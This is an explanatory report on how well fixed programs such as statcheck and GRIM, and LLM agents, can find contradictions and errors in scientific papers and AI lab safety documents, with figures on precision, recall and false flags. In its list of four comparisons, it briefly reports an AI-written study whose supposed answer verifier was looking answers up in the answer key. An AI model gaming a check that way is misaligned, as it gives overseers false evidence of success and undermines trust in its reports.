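# Can AI agents reliably audit the internal consistency of institutional claims?

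## What a consistency audit checks and what it cannot show

A consistency audit searches for contradictions in what an institution has put on record: the statements within one document, the successive versions of that document, and the data and logs behind it. It checks whether all of these can be true together, but not whether any of them is true. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of the reading, so an auditor can cover far more documents than people could check by hand, provided that the models' findings are reliable.

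A paper about kitchen utensils contains a simple example. In September 2024 the journal *Chemosphere* published *From e-waste to living space* (2024), a study of flame retardants in black plastic household goods by Megan Liu and Erika Schreder of the advocacy group Toxic-Free Future and Sicco Brandsma of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. They estimated that people who cooked with contaminated utensils would take in 34,700 nanograms a day of one flame retardant, BDE-209. They compared this with the reference dose of the US Environmental Protection Agency, a daily amount unlikely to do harm, which is 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. For an adult of 60 kilograms they gave the dose as 42,000 nanograms a day, so the estimated intake looked alarmingly close to the limit. The right figure, as Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2024), in *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’*, acknowledged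 that December, is ten times higher:

7,000 ng per kg × 60 kg = 420,000 ng per day

The intake was about 8% of the reference dose, not 83% as the first version had implied. Finding the error required only arithmetic, with no knowledge of chemistry. The error inspired the Black Spatula Project, an open effort to test whether LLMs can find errors in scientific papers.

It is harder to say how much the error mattered. Toxic-Free Future (2025) argued that the findings stood because the comparison with the reference dose appeared in neither the abstract nor the conclusion. Andrew Turner, a biogeochemist who had no part in the study, said in Scientific American's *Flame Retardants in Black Plastic Spatulas Concern Scientists* that the amounts were less harmful, measured against the agency's guidance, than the researchers had first stated. An audit can establish that a multiplication is wrong, but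 someone who knows the subject still has to work out how much the error affects the findings.

### Claims, flags and how to count them

The unit of an audit is the claim, a statement that someone could check on its own. One sentence often contains several claims. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) gives the example of a paper whose author downloaded data from the US Census Bureau, ran a particular kind of regression, and found a positive effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. This description contains at least four claims. A checker could compare the data source with the data file, the method with the code, and the two numbers with the code's output, and any one claim could fail its check while the others passed.

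Claims contradict one another if they cannot all be true when their terms keep the same meaning. A flag is a checker's unconfirmed report of a contradiction. Adjudication means checking the flag against the source text to decide whether it is right.

Skipping adjudication can be embarrassing. In November 2026, a widely shared post on X presented 872 unadjudicated flags from an audit with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 as "major errors" in astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) replied that many of the errors were the model's own. Durrett's colleague Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, looked at a few of the papers he already knew. The first item on the list concerned a claim that simulations match observations. Torrey thought the claim was perhaps generous but backed by evidence, and so not an error.

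Four measures describe how well a checker performs. Suppose a report contains 500 checkable claims, 20 of which are contradictory, and a checker raises 25 flags, 15 of which are confirmed by adjudication.

| | Contradictory claims | Sound claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 470 | 475 |
| Total | 20 | 480 | 500 |

Precision is the share of flags that are real contradictions, here 15 of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of real contradictions that the checker flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of sound claims that the checker flags, here 10 of 480, or about 2%. The base rate is the share of all checked claims that are contradictory, here 20 of 500, or 4%.

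People often quote a "rate of false alarms" without saying whether they mean the share of flags that are wrong or the share of sound claims that get flagged. heise online's *No more calculation errors?* gave the Black Spatula Project's rate as around ten percent. If that is a share of flags, about nine flags in ten are right. If it is a share of sound claims, which far outnumber contradictory ones, the checker in the table would raise 48 false flags alongside its 15 true ones, and about three flags in four would be wrong.

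An auditor can measure precision, the share of flags that are correct, by checking each flag. Recall, the share of all contradictions that get flagged, is harder to measure because some contradictions may be unknown. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published mathematics papers. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and all five mistakes were real. Precision was therefore perfect, though on a very small sample, and recall is unknown because the AI may have missed mistakes in the other papers. To estimate recall, testers plant errors in documents and count how many the checker finds, or they use natural errors, which are authors' own mistakes that a correction, a retraction or an expert check has since exposed.

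A recall figure also means little without its false-positive rate. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had a model read short computer programs, some of them defective, and counted a program as flagged if the model objected to it in any of eight readings. The model caught 30.0% of the defective programs and wrongly flagged 16.0% of the correct ones. Pooling twenty readings from three groups of models raised recall to 48.2% and the false-positive rate to 36.0%. Measuring the false-positive rate also requires knowing which items are sound. In later studies, Dong checked the flags on supposedly clean reports and datasets and found that some identified real defects introduced accidentally when the test was built.

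### Four comparisons

An auditor can set a claim against four kinds of thing:

- Another claim in the same document. A dose of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram cannot come to 42,000 for a person of 60 kilograms.
- An earlier version of the document. Google DeepMind's safety policy once described a threshold as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates"; as Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, found, a later version dropped both the multiple and the dates, while the company's announcement called its capability levels "sharpened".
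- The institution's own records. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes a study, written by an AI agent, whose code showed that a supposed verifier of answers was looking them up in the answer key.
- The rules of probability. A forecaster cannot give an event a 30% chance of happening by the end of 2027 and a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2028, because the longer period includes the shorter.

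The comparisons need different materials. The published text is often enough to check arithmetic and probability. The auditor needs a saved copy of the old version to compare it with the new one. Records are the hardest to get, since an institution may never release them.

AI companies publish several kinds of document that suit a consistency audit. One is the safety framework, a lab's standing policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are examples. Zhu explains that these policies now have legal weight. Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must maintain such a framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. A California law requires large developers to publish their frameworks and, within thirty days of a material change,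 to publish the new text with a justification.

A system card is the report a lab publishes with a model, giving its test results and safety findings. A risk report argues for an estimate of the catastrophic risk that a lab's models pose at a given date. An evaluation report, by the lab or by outsiders, gives the method and results of a particular test or set of tests. A forecast record is a dated list of predictions, often given as probabilities, with the outcomes so far. A framework states what a lab promises to do, so an auditor wants to know what the lab promised last year, whereas for a system card the test logs matter more.

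### Why consistency is not truth

After the first correction to the black-plastic paper, its arithmetic agreed. The reference dose was 420,000 nanograms a day, and 34,700 was indeed an order of magnitude lower. The paper was still wrong. In July 2025 Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2025), in *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’*, explained that they had misinterpreted a formula from an earlier study by other researchers, which estimates how much flame retardant a person takes in from hot cooking oil. Their new calculation used the median level in the contaminated utensils, 250,000 nanograms per gram, and a transfer rate into the oil of 11.7%:

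0.27 × 250,000 × 0.117 ≈ 7,900 ng per day

The old estimate was more than four times too high. Comparing it with the reference dose would never have exposed the mistake, which came from misreading someone else's study. Retraction Watch's *Viral paper on black plastic kitchen utensils earns second correction* quotes a letter accompanying the second correction, in which Mark Jones, an industrial chemist, argued that mathematical and methodological errors remained.

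Dong tested this limit experimentally. A fixed program traced each number in a set of scientific reports to a results file and a run log. It flagged all 49 reports in which these disagreed. In another 25 cases, the report, results file and log all contained the same wrong result, and the program flagged none of them. A model auditor flagged 23 of the 25, and on a later count 21 of those flags included a sound finding about the fault. Since the three records agreed in these cases, the model must have been reviewing the work itself rather than checking its consistency. A reader who accepts its flags is therefore relying on its judgement of the science.

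The opposite case, in which an honest document contradicts itself, is just as common. Someone may drop a zero, or a term may change its meaning between pages so that two correct figures seem to conflict. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system for running research projects. According to its abstract, scientists working with AI auditors identified 14 times more valid errors than scientists reviewing by hand, but the introduction gives the advantage as ninefold. A checker that compared only the numbers would flag this. Both figures can be right, however, because the abstract refers to valid errors and the introduction refers to the proportion of findings that matched errors the experimenters had inserted.

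Even a confirmed contradiction is not evidence of bad faith. Zhu calls a change to a safety framework "silent" when the company does not identify it in its own account of the revision, and says the word implies nothing about motive.

A document can also pass an audit by being vague. A later evaluation report could contradict a threshold of twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress, but the wording that replaced it, "substantially accelerating from historical rates", is much harder to contradict. A policy written entirely in such phrases would pass a consistency audit with no flags and would commit the company to very little.

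### What an LLM agent adds to a fixed program

A fixed program applies rules that a person wrote in advance. In CrossAudit, the system in Dong's experiments, the rules require every quantity to carry a unit, every input file to exist, and every number in a report to have a note naming the file and passage it came from. The program then checks the note against the file. Where Dong ran both kinds of checker, the fixed one flagged no clean items. But it relies on these notes, which ordinary reports lack.

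An LLM can work from running text. In the black-plastic paper, it could pick out the dose per kilogram, the body weight and their stated product, and recognise that "would approach" the reference dose is a claim about the relative size of two numbers. But it can also misread. In another of Dong's studies, a model checked programs that each carried out one step of a research problem. When the instructions opened with the whole problem, the model flagged 68.7% of the correct programs, in some cases because a single step did not solve the whole problem. When the instructions named the step as the task, it flagged 36.0%, but recall also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%.

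An agent is an LLM that can use tools and choose its own next action, so it can open other files that the text refers to. Queen and colleagues built audit agents that search a research project's logs, code and saved stages for the evidence behind a claim. In a test with planted errors, their auditor scored 96.5% on F1, which combines precision and recall.

Agents can also run code to test an objection. Maier summarises an experiment in which 936 AI agents spent twelve weeks writing studies and reviewing one another's work. Reviewers that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. They then raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions admitted the limitation and the reviewers could not tell an admission from a hidden fault. An editor later turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. The tests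 showed that 77 of the 156 major criticisms overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The label "major" was therefore a rough guide at best, and the editor had to run the code to find out which objections were serious.

In all of these experiments, the auditor could in principle access the code and data. An outsider auditing a company's system card usually has only the text, so the results for text-only reviewers are probably the better guide to what an agent can do in that case.

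## Recalculating reported numbers with fixed rules

Statcheck is a free program that Sacha Epskamp and Michèle Nuijten wrote to find contradictory statistics in psychology papers. Researchers have run it on tens of thousands of articles and critics have examined its mistakes, so there is good evidence on how well a program with fixed rules can check published text.

Psychologists who test whether two groups differ usually report three numbers. A test statistic, such as t, measures the difference relative to the scatter in the data. The degrees of freedom reflect the size of the sample. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no difference. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below .05. The test statistic and the degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so anyone can recompute it without seeing the data.

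Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, describe the program's four steps:

1. It converts the article to plain text.
2. It searches for results in the exact format that the American Psychological Association (APA) prescribes, such as "t(28) = 2.20, p = .01", where 28 is the degrees of freedom.
3. It recomputes the p-value from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom.
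4. It compares the recomputed p-value with the reported one and flags the result if they disagree.

For t(28) = 2.20, the p-value is about .036, so statcheck flags the reported .01. Rounding cannot explain the gap, because a printed 2.20 could be anything from 2.195 to 2.205, which changes the p-value by less than .001. Both .01 and .036 are below .05, so the result is significant either way and statcheck labels the mismatch an inconsistency. If the two values were on opposite sides of .05, statcheck would label it a gross inconsistency, or a decision inconsistency in later versions.

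Rounding matters more when the p-value is close to .05. For t(28) = 2.0, the recomputed p-value is .055, which seems to contradict a reported "p < .05". But the unrounded t could have been as high as 2.05, with a p-value of .0498, so statcheck lets the result pass. This tolerance also lets through some results that a reader would question. The program's manual, *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*, gives the example of a "significant difference" reported as t(99) = 1.95, p = .05. The recomputed value is .054, which is not significant but rounds to .05.

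A flag does not show which number is wrong. Nuijten and colleagues give the example of a paper that reports F(2, 56) = 1.203, p < .001. If the author meant 12.03, the p-value is correct.

### What statcheck found

Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight psychology journals and extracted 258,105 p-values. The program flagged 9.7% of them as inconsistent and 1.4% as grossly inconsistent. Of the 16,695 articles with results it could extract, 49.6% had at least one inconsistency and 12.9% had at least one gross inconsistency.

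The share of articles with a flag is much higher than the share of p-values with one because a typical article contains many tests. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had the highest share of articles with an inconsistency, 57.6%, but one of the lowest error rates per p-value, because its articles reported more tests. Ranking AI labs by the number of flags in their reports would likewise penalize labs that publish more numbers, since a checker would have more to flag.

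P-values reported as significant were also grossly inconsistent more often than those reported as nonsignificant (1.56% against 0.97%). Authors may have rounded p-values down on purpose or checked favorable results less carefully, or journals may have been more willing to publish mistakes that produced a significant result. These rates don't show which explanation is correct.

Etemady and Roettger (2025), in *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental linguistics*, repeated the exercise on 82,991 tests from thirteen journals and found almost the same shares of articles, 49% and 12%. They then read the text around 164 of the decision inconsistencies. In 132 of the 155 they could interpret, the article's conclusion matched the reported p-value. In the other 23, it matched the recomputed value, which suggests a typing error. Not all of the 132 are false findings, because in some the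 misprint may be in the test statistic.

Some journals now run statcheck on submissions. *Implementing statcheck during peer review* (2024) reports that inconsistencies fell more steeply at those journals than at comparable ones.

### How often its flags are right

These prevalence figures count statcheck's flags, and nobody individually verified the quarter of a million p-values. To test the flags' accuracy, the developers compared statcheck's output with 1,120 results from 48 articles that other researchers had checked by hand. *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017) gives a sensitivity (recall) of 85.3% to 100% and a specificity, the share of sound results left unflagged, of 96.0% to 100%. Both measures cover only the 685 results, about 61%, that statcheck could read.

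Pleunes (2025), in *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, reprints the counts behind these percentages. They also yield the program's precision:

| Setting and definition of an error | Correct flags | False flags | Errors missed among results read | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34 | 26 | 0 | 57% |
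| One-tailed detection on | 29 | 19 | 5 | 60% |
| Default, stricter definition | 52 | 8 | 0 | 87% |
| One-tailed detection on, stricter definition | 47 | 1 | 5 | 98% |

In the default setting, more than four flags in ten were wrong, even though specificity was 96%. Only about one result in twenty was inconsistent, so wrongly flagging about 4% of the consistent results produced almost as many flags as the real errors did.

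All 26 false flags came from the program's assumptions. In seven cases the paper reported "p = .000". Statcheck treats this as an error because a p-value cannot be exactly zero, but the human checkers had let it pass. In eleven cases the researchers had applied a statistical correction that statcheck does not allow for. The remaining eight were one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the direction the researcher predicted and so halve the p-value. Statcheck assumes that tests are two-tailed. The stricter definition counts the first two groups, 18 results, as real errors. Statcheck raised the same 60 flags under both definitions, so its precision rose from 57% to 87% only because the definition of an error changed.

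An optional setting handles one-tailed tests. If "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional" appears anywhere in the article, statcheck accepts any result that would be correct as a one-tailed test. The setting removed seven false flags but made statcheck miss five real errors, since the word may refer to a different test.

In its default setting, statcheck caught every error among the results it could read, so any errors it missed were among the 435 results it could not read. In an earlier comparison on nearly the same articles, Nuijten and colleagues found that most of the unread results either had an extra number between the test statistic and the p-value or appeared in a table.

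### The dispute over corrected p-values

A researcher who runs many tests will get some significant results by chance, so statisticians recommend correcting for the number of tests. One method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the .05 threshold by that number. Some authors instead multiply the p-value, so that .01 becomes .03 after three tests. The test statistic and degrees of freedom don't change, so statcheck flags the new p-value as inconsistent with them. Other corrections reduce the degrees of freedom when the data violate an assumption of the test, but authors often report the original degrees of freedom beside the corrected p-value.

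Thomas Schmidt, an experimental psychologist, discovered this when a project that posted statcheck reports online in bulk covered two of his papers. In *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2017), he reports that 4 of the 18 flags on one paper were real mistakes, as was 1 of the 17 on the other. He also pointed out that statcheck is likely to flag a paper that makes the necessary statistical corrections, but passes one that wrongly omits them.

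The developers had expected few such cases. Nuijten and colleagues had found the word "Bonferroni" in only 0.3% of their articles, but Schmidt found it in 7.6% of the roughly 800 papers on his own computer. He also noted that two of the 49 papers in the developers' first validity check used the Huynh-Feldt correction, which they had put at 0.03% of articles. At that rate, the chance of finding two or more in a sample of 49 is about one in 10,000.

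In the 2017 validity study, the developers conceded that statistical corrections were more common than they had thought, but denied that these explained the high error rate in psychology. They looked at articles with five kinds of correction and found that corrections accounted for 97 of 798 inconsistencies (12.2%). Their manual advises authors to report degrees of freedom that match the corrected p-value, so that readers can check it.

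The developers' answer works for the literature as a whole, because a great many flags would remain even if an eighth were removed. It doesn't much help an author whose paper uses corrections throughout. An auditor of a single institution faces much the same problem as Schmidt's readers, because one unusual but legitimate convention can produce most of the flags in a document.

### Results the program cannot read

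Schmidt also recalculated statcheck's recall. The developers' figure of 85.3% covers only the results statcheck had read, where it caught 29 of 34 errors. Schmidt estimated that the 435 unread results contained about 22 more errors, which lowers recall to 29 of 56, or 52%. Both calculations are correct, but the 52% is the better guide to how many of a paper's errors statcheck will find, because the 85.3% measures only how well it judges results it can read.

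Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested statcheck on 187 short strings of made-up results. He lists 21 patterns that it never detected, including a semicolon in place of a comma, square brackets, and a thousands separator in the degrees of freedom. It also failed to detect an impossible p-value of 3.45. This is a weakness in a program its developers call a spellchecker, because many typing errors make a result unreadable, and statcheck then skips it without warning the user.

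Böschen also found misreadings that cause false flags. Statcheck has trouble with the chi-square symbol (χ²), and its loose search for that symbol picks up other statistics. When he labelled results with each letter of the alphabet in upper and lower case, the program detected 46 of the 52 and treated 43 of them as chi-square tests. One of Schmidt's 14 false flags was also a misread chi-square, so not every false flag comes from a statistical assumption.

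Nuijten answered in January 2025 with the paper *Statcheck does what it is designed to do*. According to *Statistical Errors in Primary Studies*, a blog post about a research hackathon, she acknowledged that the program does not reliably extract all test statistics. According to the statcheck website, it detects about 60% of tests in typical psychology journals, and the semicolon and the square brackets are among the reasons it misses others. The two sides agree on most of the facts, but Böschen thinks a checker that skips so much is unfit for its purpose, whereas the developers offer it for results in one standard format. A report without flags may be one that statcheck could not read, so an auditor should always state how many results a program checked.

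### Impossible averages

The GRIM test, which Nicholas Brown and James Heathers published in 2016, needs only an average and a sample size. The name stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". Suppose 20 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and a paper reports a mean of 3.47. The answers must add up to a whole number, but

3.47 × 20 = 69.4

The nearest possible totals are 69 and 70, which give means of 3.45 and 3.50. No set of answers produces 3.47, so the mean, the sample size or the description of the data must be wrong.

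The possible means lie 1/(N × L) apart, where N is the number of people and L is the number of questions averaged into each person's score. If each of the 20 people had answered five questions, the 100 answers could total 347, which would give a mean of 3.47. The test therefore can't rule out any mean reported to two decimal places once N × L reaches 100. For a percentage with one decimal place, the limit is 1,000.

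Brown and Heathers applied GRIM to 71 papers and found at least one impossible mean in about half. They also misapplied it to one article by treating an average over several questions as the score for a single question, though the article had described the score correctly.

Deciding what to do with a flagged study is harder than the arithmetic, and a misprinted p-value is a poor reason to discard a whole study. The hackathon team used statcheck and GRIM to screen a meta-analysis that pooled eight earlier studies, and the tools flagged four of them. Leaving these out more than doubled the estimated effect, from 0.22 to 0.55, mainly because three of the four had found an effect in the opposite direction.

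### Using a language model to find the inputs

Pleunes tried to solve the reading problem by having a language model extract the numbers and ordinary code do the calculation. For statcheck, he used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which read each article in 500-word pieces. He ran the model on every article three times and kept the most frequent output.

The program found 805 of the 869 results in a hand-checked set of 40 articles. Pleunes argued that 51 of the 64 missed results did not belong in the set, mostly because they had no p-value. Without those 51, the program's detection rate was 98.4%. It flagged 64 results as errors, and 53 of those flags were right, or 60 if "p = .000" counts as an error. Three of the remaining four false flags occurred because the model had confused "<" with ">". The comparison with statcheck's 61% detection rate somewhat favors the new program, because Pleunes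 left out eight articles whose tables were missing from the web version. Still, the program found more results in 40 articles than statcheck had in 48.

The same approach failed for GRIM, even with the larger GPT-4o and pieces of 1,000 words. The program flagged 117 means in 40 articles, but only 20 of these (17%) were among the 61 that Brown and Heathers had marked as inconsistent. It also raised 13 flags in ten articles that contained nothing GRIM could test. Brown warned Pleunes that his and Heathers's markings were incomplete, so the true precision may be a little higher, but probably not enough to make the program useful.

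The calculation for GRIM is easier than the one for a p-value, but its inputs are harder to find. A test statistic, its degrees of freedom and its p-value usually appear together, whereas a mean may be in a table, the sample size pages earlier, and the description of the questions elsewhere. The model often matched a mean with the wrong sample size or mistook a measurement with decimals for a whole-number score. Pleunes had split the articles into pieces because they were too long to process whole. Current models can process far more text at once and would probably do better, but they would still have to match each mean to its sample size.

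### Formal proofs

Mathematics has the strictest rules. A formal proof states every definition and step in a language that a computer can check, and the computer accepts a step only if it follows from what came before. Translating a published proof into such a language can therefore expose gaps and mistakes.

When an AI system translates mathematics into a formal proof, a fixed program checks the result, much as in Pleunes's approach. But a formal proof has to state its assumptions, so there is no need to guess at details such as whether a test was one-tailed. The check also establishes more than consistency, because a theorem that follows from the axioms is true if the axioms are. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. An AI lab's report has no axioms, and most of its claims are about events that no proof could settle, so formal checking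 is useful only for the report's mathematics.

### The same arithmetic in a lab report

The evidence on statcheck and GRIM comes from journal articles. It is an inference that their methods would also work on an AI lab's report, though the arithmetic does not depend on the subject.

GRIM is a natural fit for percentages. Suppose a system card gives a pass rate of 61.7% on 40 tasks, each marked pass or fail. With one attempt per task, that rate is impossible, because the possible rates are 2.5 points apart and the nearest are 60.0% and 62.5%. But with three attempts per task, 74 passes out of 120 gives 61.7%. The auditor has to find the number of attempts before flagging the figure, and can't use the test if the lab gave partial credit.

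Totals can expose an error even in a careful document. The 2017 validity study of statcheck originally listed five false flags for the setting in the last row of the table above, instead of the correct one. With five, the four counts for that setting added up to 689 results, although the program had read only 685. Pleunes noticed the mistake when he recalculated the percentages, which matched one false flag rather than five, and the developers corrected it.

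Confidence intervals need more caution when recalculated. For 74 passes in 120 independent attempts, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 53% to 70%. A card that reported 59% to 64% would be worth questioning, but the lab may have used another method, such as one that accounts for repeated attempts at the same task. An estimate outside its own interval is a much more reliable sign of an error.

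A program can also easily compare figures repeated across tables, such as a pass rate given in the summary and again in a later chapter. But the two rates may come from different versions of the model or different numbers of attempts, just as the ninefold and fourteenfold gains in the DiscoveryAgent paper measured different things. The auditor has to read the surrounding text to find out.

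## Searching a document for contradictions with a language model

Most contradictions in a report are between two sentences, or between a sentence and a table, and no fixed rule covers them. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker built on OpenAI's model GPT-5 on 2,500 published AI papers. In one paper on robot simulation, the checker found that the text on page 5 said a procedure ran for 500 steps, but a table on page 10 gave the number as 1,000. Nobody had written a rule about step counts, so the model had to work out from the text that both numbers described the same procedure.

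Researchers have tested such searches almost entirely on scientific papers. The reported scores cover contradictions along with many other kinds of error, including false proofs and badly designed experiments. Recall ranges from almost zero to about 90%, and much of that variation comes from how researchers set up and scored the tests.

### One prompt, many passes or a staged search

The simplest procedure is to give a model the whole document and a single prompt asking for errors. Today's models reason by writing out intermediate steps before they answer, and there is a limit to how much text they can write and keep track of. Checking a single dense proof can reach that limit. Searching for contradictions is also difficult because any two claims could conflict. A report with 500 claims contains 124,750 pairs, far too many for a model to compare one by one in writing.

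An auditor can also run the same prompt many times and pool the flags. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* why they decided against this. Suppose each pass produces ten flags and has a 10% chance of including the one critical error in a paper. After ten passes, someone has to read about 100 flags to find that error. The passes may also cover the same pages and leave others unchecked.

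Jayaram and colleagues describe the first problem as a loss of precision, but in their example about one flag in 100 points to the critical error however many passes the model makes. What grows is the amount of reading. Ten passes don't guarantee success either. If the passes are independent, the chance that at least one of them finds the error is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Their own system, the Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), works in stages:

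1. A "segmenter" agent divides the paper into sets of pages that share a theme, such as theory or experiments. The sets can overlap, and their pages need not be consecutive.
2. The same agent gives each segment a computing budget, with more for dense or difficult material.
3. Review agents check one segment each, with the full paper available as context.
4. A final agent merges their reports, removes duplicates and uses Google Search to catch references to papers or theorems that don't exist.

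The full paper in the third step is very important for a consistency audit, because an agent that saw only one chapter would miss a promise made in chapter 2 of a policy and broken in chapter 9.

OpenAIReview, an open-source system from a University of Chicago lab, reads one passage at a time, together with the neighbouring passages and a running summary of the definitions, equations and claims so far (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*). The summary lets the system notice when a symbol has changed meaning since an earlier section, but if the summary leaves out a claim, the system probably can't compare later passages with it.

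The GPT-5 checker that found the mismatched step counts uses different stages. One call to the model lists possible errors, and a second call re-examines each one and discards those that look like false alarms.

### How well one prompt did on real mistakes

The usual baseline is SPOT, a test set that Son, Hong and colleagues introduced in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (May 2025). It contains 83 papers from ten fields, with 91 naturally occurring errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged and that had led to corrections or retractions. Of these, 37 were errors in equations or proofs, 27 were duplicated or manipulated images, and 18 were values that disagreed between the text, tables and figures. Each model received a paper's text and images and a prompt asking for every error and its location.

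The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its flags were correct. Most of the other nine models scored far lower.

The true precision of o3 was probably higher than 6.1%, because SPOT's marking could count correct flags as false. A flag counted as correct only if it gave the recorded location and a second model agreed that it described the recorded error. Every other flag counted as false, even if it pointed to a real mistake that nobody had recorded. Son and colleagues thought such mistakes highly unlikely, but the later GPT-5 study makes this doubtful. Its checker raised an average of 4.7 flags per published paper, and about five in six of the flags the researchers sampled were right. Those were AI papers, however, whereas SPOT covers many fields.

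Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, tested the same model on an easier set of natural errors. The errors came from 245 papers, about half of them in mathematics, that authors had withdrawn from a preprint server with a note specifying the mistake. Each model could report up to five problems per paper. Given the papers as PDFs, o3 identified the stated error in 48.2% of cases.

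That figure depends heavily on the choice of judge. Two models served as judges, and a hit counted only if both agreed. The score would have been 50.2% with o3 as the only judge and 80.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge. Zhang and Abernethy found that Gemini sometimes guessed in the checker's favor. In one case, the author reported an error in equation 13 and the checker flagged an unnumbered equation, but Gemini rated the two as "extremely likely" to be the same.

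The judges also estimated precision by deciding whether each flag described a real problem. Of the flags o3 raised, the o3 judge accepted 36.9%, the Gemini judge accepted 55.0%, and both accepted 29.5%. No human expert checked these verdicts, so the figures mainly show how much estimated precision can vary with the judge.

### Whether repeated passes find more

In SPOT, four runs of o3 together found 37.8% of the errors, about twice the 18.4% found by a single run. These figures use a slightly different count from the recall figure above. If every error had the same 18.4% chance of being found in each run, four runs would have found about 56%. They found fewer because some errors were much harder for the model than others, and more runs did little to find those.

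More recently, Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several models on each paper three times. The extra runs found nothing new. Litvak did not vary the models' temperature, a setting that controls how much their answers differ from run to run, and suggests studying the question further. The newer models also produced long lists of points on their first run. GPT-5.5, the best of them, raised 512 about the ten papers and caught 71 of the planted errors.

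Pooling different models worked much better. All the general-purpose models together caught 91 of the 100 errors, and adding two commercial review tools brought the total to 93. Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern with OpenAIReview, which caught 71.6% of planted errors when running on GPT-5.5 and 83.3% when six models were pooled. An auditor who can run several passes should therefore use several models, although pooling also combines their false flags, as it did in Dong's experiments. Neither Litvak nor Nguyen and colleagues measured precision on the papers they tested.

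The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted a paper's statement that it reported all measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. Such a deletion creates no contradiction in the text, so a search within one document will tend to miss it. Comparing the document with an earlier version would find it easily.

### Whether a staged search beats one prompt

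Jayaram and colleagues tested PAT on part of SPOT, using 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 errors in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro with one prompt found 16 of the errors (55.2%). PAT, running on the same model, found 26 (89.7%). One error that only PAT found was in a paper on Banach spaces. With the single prompt, Gemini accepted a false claim about certain maps, whereas PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

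A gain of ten errors on the same papers is substantial, but several features of the test probably flatter PAT or the newer models:

- The marking was more lenient than in the original SPOT study. A grader model accepted any description logically equivalent to the recorded error, and one of the researchers then audited each grade.
- Jayaram and colleagues give 21.1% as the previous best result. That was o3's recall on all 91 errors, including duplicated images, which o3 never found. On equations and proofs alone, o3 had reached 62.6% with four runs.
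- PAT's final agent could use Google Search. Zhang and Abernethy had denied their models web access in case they found the authors' withdrawal notes, and a published notice might likewise have helped PAT.
- The study gives no precision figure, so a reader cannot tell how many false flags came with the 26 correct ones.

The test also compared PAT with a single pass of Gemini rather than with many passes using the same amount of computing. This comparison does not test the original argument for building PAT, which was that stages work better than repetition.

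Nguyen and colleagues ran a broader comparison of a single prompt and OpenAIReview, using the same six models for both. They planted errors in papers from eight fields and reported results for 24 papers. OpenAIReview did better with every model, and weaker models usually gained more. It raised recall from 59.8% to 71.6% with GPT-5.5, and from 31.0% to 55.8% with the cheaper DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-5.5, recall improved most for errors in prose, such as false claims and misinterpreted results, but rose only from 45.8% to 47.3% for small changes to formulas. A reader can often catch those changes within a single equation, so a running summary adds little.

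Splitting a review into stages doesn't guarantee an improvement. Another open-source system, coarse, assigns agents to separate sections and then edits their combined comments. With DeepSeek, it caught 20.7% of the errors, fewer than DeepSeek caught with a single prompt. The commercial tool Reviewer3 caught 26.5%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that both tools did badly because they report only five to ten high-priority comments per paper. An editing stage that shortens a report can easily remove comments that identify real errors.

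In the most detailed test of recent models, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (November 2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. They compared their own staged system, Skepthical, with single models and with Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that can run programs. Skepthical has separate modules for mathematics, numbers, citations and general problems. It checks calculations with code and compares statements about other papers with the papers themselves.

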